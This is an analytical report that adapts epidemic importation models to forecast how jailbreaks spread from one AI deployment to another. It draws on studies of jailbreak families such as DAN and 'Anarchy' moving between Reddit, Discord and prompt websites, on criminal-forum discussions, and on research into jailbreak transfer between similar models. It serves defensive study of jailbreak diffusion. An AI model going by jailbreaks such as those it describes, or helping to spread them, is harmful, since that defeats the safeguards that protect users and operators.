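Travel volumes can also show where imported cases may have gone undetected. In *Identifying Locations with Possible Undetected Imported Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, De Salazar, Niehus and colleagues (2020) compared the number of imported cases reported by February 4, 2020 with air traffic from Wuhan in 49 countries that an international index rated highly for detecting outbreaks. Each additional 31 passengers a day was associated with about one additional case. The researchers used this relationship to predict the number of cases in 194 countries.

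Indonesia had reported no imported cases, though five were expected. If five was the right expectation, the chance of having none was below 1%. Thailand had reported 16 fewer cases than expected, and Singapore 12 more. These results held up when De Salazar and colleagues changed the assumptions in eight ways. The method doesn't require any estimate of the outbreak in Wuhan, but it compares each country with what good surveillance systems typically found. Singapore's high count suggests that even some of those systems were missing cases. A similar comparison might identify an AI company that reports surprisingly few jailbreaks.

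Other studies estimated when the missed cases arrived. *Estimating internationally imported cases during the early COVID-19 pandemic* predicted about ten imported cases in 26 African destinations by the end of February 2020, with 90% of them arriving between January 17 and February 7. Egypt confirmed the continent's first case on February 14. *A measure to estimate the risk of imported COVID-19 cases* also found that undetected infections had probably reached Seoul before the city's first confirmed case. Such predictions are hard to check because an imported infection that dies out may leave no record.

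Late detection also complicates tests of arrival-time models, because those tests have to use recorded dates. *Tracing and analysis of 288 early SARS-CoV-2 infections outside China* found that the average time from travel to detection fell from 14.5 days on January 5, 2020 to 6 days on February 1. The recorded gap between the virus reaching one country in early January and another in early February could therefore be more than a week too short, and a model that predicted both arrivals correctly could seem wrong.

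### What travel restrictions did to arrival times

Wuhan's quarantine began on January 23, 2020, too late to keep the virus inside the city. *Risk for Transportation of 2019 Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19) from Wuhan to Cities* estimated that by the day before, 131 of 370 other Chinese cities had more than a 50% chance of having received an infected traveller.

The restrictions did reduce later exports. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics of Novel Coronavirus* extrapolated the earlier exponential growth in cases outside China, which gave 321 expected cases between January 28 and February 6. Countries reported 95, or 70% fewer. Slower transmission inside Wuhan under lockdown may explain some of the difference.

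This result is a number of cases, not a delay. Under the two-city formula, a lasting 70% cut in travel delays the virus's arrival in a new place by about 5 days if infections double every 2.9 days, or 13 days if they double every 7.4. Direct evidence of such delays is weak. *Importation models for travel-related SARS-CoV-2 cases reported in Newfoundland and Labrador* (Mohammadi, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) cites systematic reviews that found that travel measures may have reduced and delayed cases from Wuhan. The reviews rated the overall evidence low-quality, and most of it came from models with little real-world data.

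### How accurate a forecast can be with good travel data

In *Analysis and Applications of Population Flows in a Networked SEIRS Epidemic Process*, Butler, Stern and Paré (2023) used a company's detailed estimates of trips between Minnesota counties, based on smartphone locations. They compared effective distance with the date of each county's first reported COVID-19 case in 2020. The correlation was 0.53, hardly better than the 0.48 for ordinary distance. A straight line that they fitted after all the dates were known had a typical error of about 19 days. In a simulation on a network with the same travel data, the typical error was less than five days.

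Forecasts were much more accurate with regular updates. Each time the virus reached a new county, Butler and colleagues refitted the line to the 20 most recent arrivals and predicted the next ten. The average error fell to 4 days. Some of this improvement must come from predicting less far ahead, and they did not test whether extending the recent pace of arrivals would have done as well.

Mohammadi and colleagues studied the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which was also a favourable setting because it has few points of entry. They combined several sources to estimate how many people arrived and from where, and adjusted infection rates at the travellers' origins for unreported cases. One of their models used these estimates and the province's testing rules to predict how many infected travellers the province would detect each day, without using its records of such cases. This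 model performed very poorly. Statistical models fitted to those records did much better, especially when they distinguished between provinces and countries of origin. Travel data were therefore not enough without some observed importations to calibrate the model.

Systematic tests of arriving passengers could supply those observations, but Kucharski, Chung and colleagues (2023) point out in *Real-time surveillance of international SARS-CoV-2 prevalence using systematic traveller arrival screening* that countries rarely reported such results systematically during the pandemic. Tests before departure also kept some infected people off the planes, so the passengers who landed did not represent the population they came from.

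Even with measured travel data, a forecaster at the start of an epidemic should expect to miss the arrival date in a given place by weeks. Chance alone can easily shift the date by a week, and errors in the growth rate or delays in detection can add to the miss. Errors of only a few days seem realistic just for the next few arrivals, once there have been enough earlier arrivals to calibrate the model. Forecasts of the order in which the epidemic reaches different places are more trustworthy, provided that the places differ severalfold in how much traffic they receive from the source.

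## What would an importation model for jailbreaks look like?

The two-city formula requires a group of carriers that grows exponentially and a small, steady chance that each carrier crosses to somewhere new, but it doesn't require air travel. Jamieson-Lane and Blasius point out that their equations are equivalent to ones Goldie and Coldman published in 1979 to work out when a treatment-resistant cell would first appear in a tumour. In that case, the carriers are cancer cells, and mutation takes the place of travel.

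Jailbreaks might be another such case. The model below is a new construction by analogy, and the inputs in its worked cases are invented.

### Matching the parts

In the table, a holder is a person who has a working jailbreak and could try it elsewhere.

| Disease model | Jailbreak model | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Infected person | Holder | A holder decides whether and where to use the jailbreak |
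| City | Deployment | One person can use several deployments on the same day |
| Infecting someone | Passing the jailbreak on | A single public post can reach thousands of people |
| Travelling to another city | Trying the jailbreak on another deployment | The holder does not have to leave the first one |
| Daily chance of travelling, *w*/*N* | Trial rate, *m* | Airlines count passengers, but nobody publishes counts of trials |
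| First infected person to arrive | First successful use | Many trials may fail first |

The trial rate *m* is how many times per day an average holder tries the jailbreak on the second deployment, B. The model also needs a transfer probability σ, the chance that a jailbreak made for one deployment works on another. Multiplying *m* by σ gives the average number of successful trials per holder per day, much as the disease formula can count only the imported cases that start an outbreak.

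Recovery is harder to translate, and the model leaves it out. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, the "recovered" category includes AI sessions that someone has reset from outside, which can become susceptible again. A fix to the first deployment, A, resembles such a reset more than a patient's recovery, because it stops the jailbreak there for every holder on the same day. But the holders still know the technique, and its failure on A may give them a reason to try B.

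### Venues and deployments

In the disease model, a city is both where people infect each other and where travellers set out from. A chatbot has only the second role, because its users normally talk to it in private and never meet. People learn about jailbreaks in venues (online places such as forums, chat servers and prompt websites) and then use the jailbreaks on deployments.

The model therefore needs two layers. The venues determine how fast the number of holders grows, while the deployments determine what happens when holders try the jailbreak. If venue *v* has *H*ᵥ holders who each make *m*ᵥ trials a day on B, the hazard of a first success on B is

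σ Σᵥ *m*ᵥ*H*ᵥ

Suppose 90 holders read a forum devoted to A, and each tries the jailbreak on B once every 1,000 days on average. Another ten read a general AI forum, and each tries it on B once every 20 days. The first group makes 0.09 trials a day and the second 0.5, so a tenth of the holders make 85% of the trials. Before the jailbreak reached the general forum, the hazard at B was less than a sixth of what it is now. A forecaster who knew only the total number of holders would miss most of this increase.

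Separate layers have a precedent in disease modelling. Wang and Yang simulated outbreaks in 60 regions, with air travel and commuting as separate layers. The disease spread faster when they aligned the layers with each region's population size, but only if it started in a hub. The difference in timing was close to zero when it started in a median-sized or randomly chosen region. The venue where a jailbreak first appears could similarly affect how fast it spreads.

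In their simulations, the disease took 1,448 different routes between regions at least once, and 92% of these appeared in fewer than a fifth of the runs. So even with a good map of the venues, it might be hard to predict which forum will carry a jailbreak to B's users.

If the number of holders grows at the same rate in every venue, the two layers reduce to one equation with that growth rate and an average value of *m*. The derivation uses this simpler version.

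### Deriving the arrival time

One person finds a jailbreak for A on day 0. The number of people who know it grows exponentially at rate λ, reaching e^(λ*t*) on day *t*. Each person tries it on B *m* times a day, and each trial works with probability σ. For now, the model treats the trials as independent, although a technique that fails once on B may well fail every time. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* makes a similar simplification when it calculates the chance that at least one AI session goes wrong, but only as a baseline, because shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster.

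The hazard on day *t* is *m*σe^(λ*t*). Adding it up from day 0 gives the expected number of successes so far:

*a*(e^(λ*t*) − 1), where *a* = *m*σ/λ

The probability that the jailbreak has not yet worked on B is therefore

*S*(*t*) = exp(−*a*(e^(λ*t*) − 1))

The quantity *a* is the number of successes one holder would expect on B in 1/λ days, the time it takes the number of holders to multiply by about 2.7. It measures how fast the jailbreak crosses to B compared with how fast it spreads among people. The corresponding quantity in the disease formula is *w*/*N*λ, which was 1/2,000 in the worked example of a city of 10 million.

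The mean arrival time is the area under the curve *S*(*t*). Substituting *x* = *a*e^(λ*t*) turns this area into

(1/λ) e^*a* E₁(*a*)

Here E₁ is the exponential integral, a standard function whose value at *a* is the area under the curve e^(−*x*)/*x* from *x* = *a* onwards. It has no exact formula in terms of ordinary powers and logarithms, but mathematical software calculates it directly.

When *a* is small, e^*a* is close to 1 and E₁(*a*) is close to −ln *a* − 0.577. The mean is then approximately

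(1/λ)(−ln *a* − 0.577)

This is the formula that Gautreau and colleagues derived for two cities, with *m*σ in place of *w*/*N*. The shortcut differs from the exact version only in the −1 in the expected number of successes, which the disease derivation dropped because it had little effect.

### Three worked cases

Suppose the number of holders grows at λ = 0.1 per day, doubling every seven days, and three in ten trials work on B (σ = 0.3). The cases differ only in how often holders try the jailbreak on B.

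| Trials on B per holder | *a* | Shortcut | Exact mean | Nine arrivals in ten fall between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 200 days (*m* = 0.005) | 0.015 | 36.2 days | 36.9 days | Days 15 and 53 |
| One every 20 days (*m* = 0.05) | 0.15 | 13.2 days | 17.0 days | Days 3 and 30 |
| One every 2 days (*m* = 0.5) | 1.5 | −9.8 days | 4.5 days | Days 0.3 and 11 |

In the first case, holders try the jailbreak on B about as often as some people fly abroad. Jamieson-Lane and Blasius justify their assumption that travel is rare by noting that the vast majority of people take international flights at most once or twice a year. The shortcut is off by less than a day, and about 40 holders exist by the mean arrival date.

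With ten times as many trials, the shortcut predicts the jailbreak's arrival at B almost four days too early. With a hundred times as many, it predicts arrival ten days before anyone has discovered the jailbreak.

The exact mean still assumes smooth growth from the first holder, which is unrealistic when there are only one or two. The branching-process equation allows for a slow or a lucky start. With no recovery, and *m*σ in place of the travel rate, its solution has a mean of

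(1/λ) ln(1 + 1/*a*)

This gives 42 days, 20 days and 5.1 days for the three cases. Random early growth therefore delays the average arrival by five days when trials are rare and by less than one day when they are common. The formula is also practical because it needs only a logarithm and can never give a negative answer.

### Why the shortcut gives an impossible date

Dropping the −1 is equivalent to assuming the outbreak was already growing before day 0. A week before the discovery there would have been half a holder, a week before that a quarter, and so on, each with some chance of succeeding on B. If *a* is small, these fractional holders contribute almost nothing. Gautreau and colleagues' result requires that the formula assign negligible probability to times before day 0. That probability is 1.5% in the first case, 14% in the second and 78% in the third.

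An importation model requires movement between populations to be rare relative to growth within them, which is usually true of air travel. But a person who uses several AI systems can find a jailbreak on one and paste it into another a minute later.

When this happens often, person-to-person spread stops being important. The chance that the discoverer is also the first to succeed on B is *m*σ times the exact mean arrival time. This chance is 6% in the first case, 26% in the second and 67% in the third. In the third case, two-thirds of arrivals would happen the same way if the discoverer never told anyone.

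The effect of changing each input is different too:

| Change | Mean arrival, *m* = 0.005 | Mean arrival, *m* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 days | 4.5 days |
| Halve the growth rate | 61.0 days | 5.2 days |
| Halve the trial rate or the transfer probability | 43.6 days | 7.2 days |

When trials are rare, the growth rate matters most, as it does for diseases. But halving it gives B's operator less than one extra day if trials are frequent. If *a* is large enough, the mean is 1/(*m*σ), which doesn't depend on λ.

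The network of deployments hardly matters here either. A holder can usually go straight to any public deployment, so a jailbreak rarely needs to pass through B to reach C. The route formula also stops making sense. The length of a link would be −ln *a* − 0.577, which is −0.98 in the third case, so each extra stop would make a route shorter.

As with diseases, the order in which a jailbreak reaches different deployments is easier to predict than the dates. For jailbreaks, though, the order depends on each deployment's trial rate and transfer probability.

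### How many people use several AI systems

In surveys, many people report using more than one AI assistant. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. She recruited them through an online research panel in June 2026 and weighted the results to represent AI users. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% chose different main assistants for different kinds of task.

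Her figures for individual products also give a minimum for how many people use both ChatGPT and Gemini. In the past month, 85.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT and 77.4% had used Gemini. These shares add up to 163%, so at least 63% of respondents must have used both, which is about three-quarters of ChatGPT's users. The shares for all eight assistants in the survey add up to 292%, an average of 2.9 assistants per person.

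Traffic data give much lower numbers. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief on mobile apps, reported in July that 86% of American users of chatbot apps used only one, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. The brief counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. In February, when Apptopia counted any app used at least once, it put the share of people using two or more at about 20%.

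On the web, roughly 20% of ChatGPT's weekly users also used Gemini in the same week, according to *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published in March. Use of several systems appears to be increasing. For most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users even visited another big provider, according to *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025), although the two figures may not cover exactly the same group.

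Much of the disagreement probably comes from differing definitions. A survey that covers a month and all devices will find more overlap than a count of phone apps that people open regularly. Members of an online panel may also be keener to use new software than the average person, even after weighting.

The looser definitions are more relevant to a first success, because one visit is enough to try a jailbreak. Apptopia's July figure excludes someone who opened a second app four times in a month. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that a growing share of firms use several models, though most still concentrate their use on one. They interpret this as experimentation, which would be enough to carry a jailbreak from one system to another. The number of holders who already use B is also not an upper limit on how many could try the jailbreak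 there, because a holder who has never used B may be able to open an account in minutes.

Holders are also unlikely to be average users. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed people in late 2025, recruiting them mainly through Reddit communities about AI and technology and through professional networks. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82% had used at least two AI models in the past six months, 53% at least three and 7% six or seven. People who look for jailbreaks may be more like this group than like the general public, though the researchers did not ask respondents about jailbreaks.

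The number of chatbots people use also varies with age. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) lists the share of American adults who ever use each of seven chatbots. The shares add up to 148% for people under 30, an average of about one and a half chatbots each, counting non-users, and to 55% for people aged 65 and over.

EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that’s causing ChatGPT to lose out* contains the figure that most resembles an airline passenger count. It reports data from the analytics company Sensor Tower on where people go after leaving ChatGPT's website. Claude received 2.1% of this traffic over six months in 2026 and 3.2% over the most recent 30 days, which made it the fifth most popular destination.

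Brockmann and Helbing's effective distance, 1 − ln *P*, could use these shares directly as *P*. The distance from ChatGPT to Claude would be 4.9 with the six-month share and 4.4 with the more recent one. But the measure assumes that infected people travel like everyone else. Almost none of these visitors have a jailbreak, and those who do may keep both sites open in separate tabs instead of leaving one for the other.

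To calculate *m* from such figures, a forecaster also needs to know how often people who use both systems try the jailbreak on the second. Suppose the jailbreak starts on ChatGPT, the second deployment is Gemini, and holders who use both try it on Gemini once every four days. If 20% of holders use both, as in Moore's weekly data, *m* is 0.05 and the mean arrival in the earlier example is 17 days. If three-quarters do, as in Zou's survey, *m* is about 0.18 and the mean is 9 days. Using Zou's figure instead of Moore's therefore roughly halves the forecast. The rate of once every four days is a guess, and no survey or traffic count measures it.

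### What an operator would have to measure

Different parties could measure the three inputs, and no one of them is in a good position to measure all three.

| Input | What someone would have to count | Who could count it | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, λ | People with a working jailbreak, day by day | A's operator sees accounts that use it; a venue's administrators see views and downloads | No public series |
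| Trial rate, *m* | Trials on B per holder per day | B's operator sees trials, but not how many holders there are | Unknown |
| Transfer probability, σ | Share of trials on B that work | B's operator, or an outside tester with access to B | Testable once someone has the jailbreak |

Post views are a poor substitute for the number of people who hold the jailbreak when estimating λ. Many readers never copy it, and others pass it on privately, where no administrator can count them. A's operator can count the accounts using the jailbreak only after it knows what to look for, and by then it will probably be working on a fix, which changes the number it is trying to measure.

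The trial rate is the hardest input to obtain because it concerns one person's behaviour on two companies' systems. Zou notes that the companies' own usage records are private and do not show what people do on competing platforms. Firms that track web traffic have some of the relevant data. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, published by OECD.AI, uses data from one such firm, SimilarWeb, that counts someone who visits ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as one visitor instead of three, so the firm must know how much the audiences overlap. It would still not know which visitors have a jailbreak or what they type.

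B's operator can measure σ most directly by running the jailbreak on its own system many times. It may also need to test rewordings, since holders will not all use the original text.

As with diseases, a forecast that starts from today also needs the current number of carriers. If there are 20 holders and none has succeeded so far, *m* becomes 20*m*, and the mean wait in the first worked case falls from 37 days to 12. An operator that mistook this jailbreak for a new discovery would expect about three times as much warning as it had.

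B's operator could avoid some of these problems by counting trials in its own logs. The hazard depends on the total number of trials per day, so the operator would not need to know how many holders there are or how often each one tries. Suppose B receives three trials a day, that number is growing at 0.1 per day, and none has worked so far. If σ is 0.3, the mean wait for the first success is one day. If σ is 0.001, it is about a month. Counting failed trials would therefore give useful warning mainly on deployments already hard to jailbreak.

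## What has been measured about how jailbreaks move between online communities?

Researchers have recorded the dates of posts in the venues where people share jailbreaks. The most detailed record covers 2023, when jailbreaks often took weeks, and occasionally months, to get from one venue to another. Nobody publishes the growth rates or trial rates that the jailbreak model needs.

### A year of jailbreaks from 14 sources

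In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They classed 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreaks, based mostly on users' own tags or the purpose of the venue.

| Type of source | Number of sources | Prompts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | 3 | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord chat servers, which people join by invitation | 6 | 1,106 | 469 |
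| Prompt websites, such as FlowGPT | 3 | 12,763 | 509 |
| Existing collections of prompts | 2 | 216 | 2 |

To follow a jailbreak from place to place, Shen and colleagues had to decide when two prompts were versions of the same jailbreak. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into the other, converted the count into a similarity score, and linked every pair that scored above 0.5. Fewer than one pair in 200 scored that high. An algorithm then sorted the linked prompts into 131 families, which they call "communities", although these are groups of prompts and not of the people who share them. The choice of algorithm made little difference, since three others produced between 127 and 140 families, but the 0.5 threshold was more of a judgement call.

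A family's first appearance at a source is the date of its earliest collected prompt there, and the lag between two sources is the gap between their first appearances. Shen and colleagues report these lags:

| Movement | Lag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From one Reddit forum to other forums and Discord | 32 days | The earliest large family |
| From Reddit or Discord to prompt websites | 23 days | Average across families |
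| From Discord to prompt websites | 109 days | One family, "Anarchy" |
| From Discord to Reddit | 142 days | "Anarchy" again |

The earliest large family includes DAN, a jailbreak that asks the model to play a character without restrictions. The family first appears in the data on January 8, 2023, in a Reddit forum for sharing prompts, and its variants appear elsewhere from February 9. The Anarchy family spread slowly, partly because people on Discord asked each other to keep it off public platforms. It reached Reddit only 17 days before its last recorded appearance anywhere.

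The usual direction of spread changed during the year. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, and two of the largest jailbreak families appeared only on FlowGPT. The 23-day average therefore applies to a route that was already becoming less important when the study ended.

### Small families and large ones

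About 90% of families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared at two sources, came from two user accounts and lasted 42 days from first prompt to last. The large families appeared at seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days.

Shen and colleagues suggest that effectiveness may explain the difference, because people pass on jailbreaks that work and drop those that don't. This is plausible, but in their tests the prompts from small families worked almost as often as those from large ones.

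Some of the contrast also comes from the number of prompts in each family. If people posted every family's prompts at random moments over the same 250 days, a family with two prompts would last 83 days on average and a family with 20 would last 226, even with equally good jailbreaks. A family with two prompts also cannot appear at seven sources. Still, the figures show that most recorded jailbreaks never travelled far, so a model that assumes steady growth from every discovery would predict too many arrivals.

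### First observed is not first present

The month that the earliest family took to spread may be due more to gaps in the records than to the jailbreak itself. Six of the eight other Reddit forums and Discord servers in the study have no recorded prompts of any kind before February 2023, so the data would not show a variant of DAN that reached one of them in mid-January. Four of the 11 largest families also first appear in the data in February, which could reflect a burst of new ideas or the start of better records.

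The date when jailbreaks first appeared at the source is also uncertain. Shen and colleagues note that people were sharing jailbreaks from the day ChatGPT was released, November 30, 2022, but they collected fewer than ten from all of December.

The recorded lag between two venues is the true lag plus the delay in detecting the jailbreak at the second venue, minus the delay in detecting it at the first. These delays can be large. If people post a jailbreak in a chat server every five days and a researcher's collection catches one post in ten, the first post it catches will come, on average, 45 days after the jailbreak first appeared there. Shen and colleagues collected only from the channels that each Discord server had set aside for prompts, so people could have discussed a jailbreak in general chat for weeks before it entered the data.

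The method also misses a crossing if someone rewrites a jailbreak so thoroughly that it scores below 0.5 against every earlier version, because it then counts the rewrite as a new family.

The 23-day average lag also excludes families that never reached a website. Late crossings were harder to observe too, because the website JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023 and the records from another, AIPRM, end in June. After that, arrivals could be observed only at FlowGPT.

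These problems resemble the detection delays that distorted recorded arrival dates for COVID-19. Researchers could estimate the average delay for a disease from patients' travel histories, but nobody has a similar estimate for forum posts.

### What newer studies add

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) built a system to monitor Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and specialist security forums for new jailbreaks and similar attacks. It checks each platform every hour, filters posts by keyword and then uses a language model to judge their relevance. Between January and May 2025 it collected 352 candidates. The researchers discarded unreadable files and merged prompts with nearly the same meaning, which left 198 unique prompts.

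They attribute 85 of these, or 43%, to Discord, 62 to Reddit, 36 to GitHub and 15 to security forums. Their method of merging prompts should recognise reworded copies better than counting edits does. The design also includes recording when each prompt appears on each platform, which a study of lags would need.

But Gasmi and colleagues have not yet used it that way. They describe their results as a snapshot, and their diagram of a jailbreak passing from forums to GitHub, Discord and finally Reddit is a hypothetical example. Their data do not establish their claim that jailbreaks are developed on Discord before moving to slower platforms. "First seen" on Discord means only that their system detected the jailbreak there first, and the system monitored only some servers. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It describes a filter that finds 2,800 unique vulnerabilities in the daily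 stream of posts, but five months of collection yielded 352 candidates.

Discord and Reddit were still major sources in early 2025. Of the jailbreaks from these two platforms in the 2023 data, 52% came from Discord, compared with 58% of the prompts from the two platforms in PrompTrend. Gasmi and colleagues did not monitor any prompt websites, so it is unknown whether the move to those sites continued.

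In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had over 229,000 users according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The forum had supplied 16% of the jailbreaks in the 2023 data, more than any other source except FlowGPT.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how long jailbreaks have taken to move between online communities since 2023. One obstacle is a shortage of dated conversations. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared jailbreak attempts from specialised communities and general platforms, but two of its datasets had no dates and several others were concentrated in short periods.

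### Criminal forums

The best recent evidence about how long jailbreaks last comes from criminal forums. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a large archive of these forums and found 97,895 threads discussing AI from November 2022 to December 2025. They read more than 3,000 closely. A later update extended the collection to July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads.

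Forum members reported early successes with jailbreaking, but since late 2024 they have complained that working methods are hard to find and usually last a few days or a week. Many consider the Chinese model DeepSeek easier to jailbreak. Others have turned to established jailbreaks for models that they can run on their own computers and that no company can update. In 2026 jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, and the methods had become more elaborate.

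A working life of a week is hard to reconcile with the slow spread between venues seen in 2023. If jailbreaks still took 23 days to reach a website, most would stop working on the original model before they got there. Either they now spread faster, or fewer of them spread. The 208 days for large families is a different measure, the time over which people kept posting variants, and nobody checked that any one prompt worked throughout.

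Hughes and colleagues used software to sort forum threads into topics and found that threads about jailbreaks and WormGPT, a chatbot sold as having no safeguards, began to increase a few months after threads about other AI topics. This shows roughly when interest in the subject began to grow, but they did not trace individual jailbreaks from forum to forum. The software could not assign a topic to 44% of the threads they checked from boards devoted to AI. They also had no access to invitation-only groups, and they acknowledge that criminals may be moving from forums to Discord and Telegram.

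Even within a single forum, interest in AI can take a long time to spread. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divided posts about fraud on Dread, a dark-web forum, by the stage of the crime they concerned. Posts about acquiring tools and techniques mentioned AI before ChatGPT existed. AI first came up 18 months after ChatGPT's release in posts about carrying out the fraud, and 27 months after it in posts about extracting the money. These posts concern AI in general, so they don't show how fast a particular jailbreak spreads. But they suggest that people on one forum can have quite separate interests, even when they could all read the same posts.

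Some criminals may also stop looking for jailbreaks. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT* (Markovic, 2026) describes a subscription service that the security company Sophos found on a hacking forum. Subscribers get answers without learning a technique they could try on another deployment, so they would not count as holders in the epidemic model.

### Can the lags calibrate the model?

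The arrival-time formula can describe a jailbreak crossing from one venue to another if the product *m*σ is replaced by a reposting rate *r*, the chance per day that a holder posts it at the second venue. With the shortcut formula, a mean lag of 23 days requires

*r* = λe^(−23λ − 0.577)

This equation has two unknowns, λ and *r*, so different pairs of values can give the same 23-day average. If the number of holders grows at λ = 0.1 per day, *r* is 0.0056 per day. If it grows at λ = 0.3, *r* is 0.00017, which is 33 times smaller. The exact formula raises the first value of *r* to 0.0071, about 41 times the second.

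The two fits, calculated here with the exact formula, disagree about nearly everything else:

| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average holder reposts once every | 141 days | 16 years |
| Holders on day 23 | 10 | About 1,000 |
| Nine crossings in ten fall between | Days 5 and 38 | Days 15 and 29 |
| Chance of crossing within a week | 7% | 0.4% |

The last row matters if jailbreaks now stop working after about a week. One fit implies that a jailbreak has a small but real chance of reaching the second venue in that time, while the other implies that it almost never does.

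More data could separate them. Faster growth makes lags less variable, so the variation in lags across many similar jailbreaks would give some information about λ. Shen and colleagues report an average lag but not how much the lags vary, and their jailbreak families probably grow at different rates, which would add to the variation. A count of holders on any one day would help more. The number of accounts posting a jailbreak is a poor substitute, because 79% of the accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, and many readers presumably never post.

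Single lags are even less informative. If a forecaster knew λ and had one lag recorded without error, chance alone would still leave a 58-fold range of plausible values for *r* between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The lags for the earliest family and for Anarchy are each a single random draw.

Anarchy also fits neither growth rate. After 142 days, it would have had about 1.5 million holders at λ = 0.1 and more holders than there are people on Earth at λ = 0.3. A small group that hardly grew is a better explanation. Ten holders who each repost about once every four years would produce an average lag of 142 days without any growth. The large families have the same problem, since growth at 0.1 per day for 208 days would give each of them a billion holders. Exponential growth can describe at most the first part of a jailbreak's spread, and the data do not show when that part ends.

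### Lags between venues are not lags between deployments

A reposting rate, however accurate, measures spread between communities rather than between AI systems. When a jailbreak moves from Reddit to a website, more people can read it, but they may all use it on the same AI model. FlowGPT asks uploaders to name the model a prompt is for, and 93% of its jailbreaks in the 2023 data were for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both of which OpenAI offered through ChatGPT. Most movement between venues therefore brought ChatGPT jailbreaks to more ChatGPT users.

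A jailbreak can also reach a second deployment without appearing in a second venue, because a Reddit reader can paste it into another chatbot and never mention the result. In the middle worked case from the previous section, where three trials in ten work, the first success on deployment B comes on day 17 on average, six days before an average jailbreak in the 2023 data would have reached a website. If one trial in a thousand worked, the first success would come around day 70, even with the same 23-day lag between venues.

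The 2023 data contain one example of movement between deployments. Shen and colleagues describe a prolific Discord user who "rapidly" adapted jailbreaks from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and to Google's Bard, but they don't date the individual moves. FlowGPT's labels might allow a better measurement, since a researcher could look up when each jailbreak family was first labeled with a second model's name. That date would show when someone offered the jailbreak for the second model, which is closer to the event an operator cares about. However, an uploader can choose a label without checking that the jailbreak works.

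## When does a jailbreak made for one model work on another?

In a partly immune city, an infected traveller can still infect the residents who are not immune. But the users of an AI deployment all face the same model and safeguards, so a jailbreak that fails for one user will probably fail for the next. In the worked cases, the transfer probability σ was set at 0.3, which was a guess. Those cases also treated every trial as independent, which is wrong and can change the forecast completely.

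### Transfer in 2023

Early jailbreaks worked easily on other models. Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreak prompts that people had written for ChatGPT. They took the prompts from the 11 largest families in their collection and tried them on six models with 390 forbidden questions.

| Model | Success without a jailbreak | Success with the most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 41% | 99.8% |
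| GPT-4 | 44% | Over 95% |
| PaLM2 | 53% | 91% |
| ChatGLM | 60% | 97% |
| Vicuna | 48% | 95% |
| Dolly | 86% | 94% |

These figures are too high to use as values of σ. The forbidden questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which the models often answered without a jailbreak. Dolly refused so little that the best jailbreak added only eight percentage points. The last column also describes the best of 55 prompts, so it shows that at least one jailbreak worked well on each model, but a typical one did worse. Even on GPT-3.5, the average success rate across all 55 was 69%.

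### Do similar models have the same weaknesses?

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for ways to predict jailbreak transfer between 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

One possible predictor was the jailbreak's strength on the model it came from, the source model. Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). A prompt's strength was its average score on the source model. The prompt counted as a success on the target model if at least one of the target's ten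 answers scored 0.5 or higher.

The other predictor was how similarly the two models represent text internally. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers listed the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly to it. They then divided the number of prompts on both models' lists by the number on at least one. If two models' lists typically shared 60 of their 100 prompts, the similarity would be 60/140, or 0.43. Values above 0.5 were rare.

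How well strength predicted success is measured by the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed, so 50% is no better than guessing. Strength on one model always predicted success on the other well when the two were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar. High similarity is therefore a reason to worry about transfer, though low similarity is not much reassurance. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues show this pattern in a graph, without a correlation coefficient.

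Even a perfect ranking would not determine σ. If only 1% of jailbreaks worked on the target, and those were the strongest on the source, the ranking would be perfect but σ would be 0.01.

Angell and colleagues also tested whether similarity causes transfer. They trained three models to imitate the answers that a model from another family gave to 52,000 harmless requests. Similarity rose in each pair, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then succeeded more often on the model it imitated. This is better evidence than a correlation, though it comes from only three pairs and one training method. The result suggests that training a model on a competitor's harmless answers may give it some of the competitor's weaknesses.

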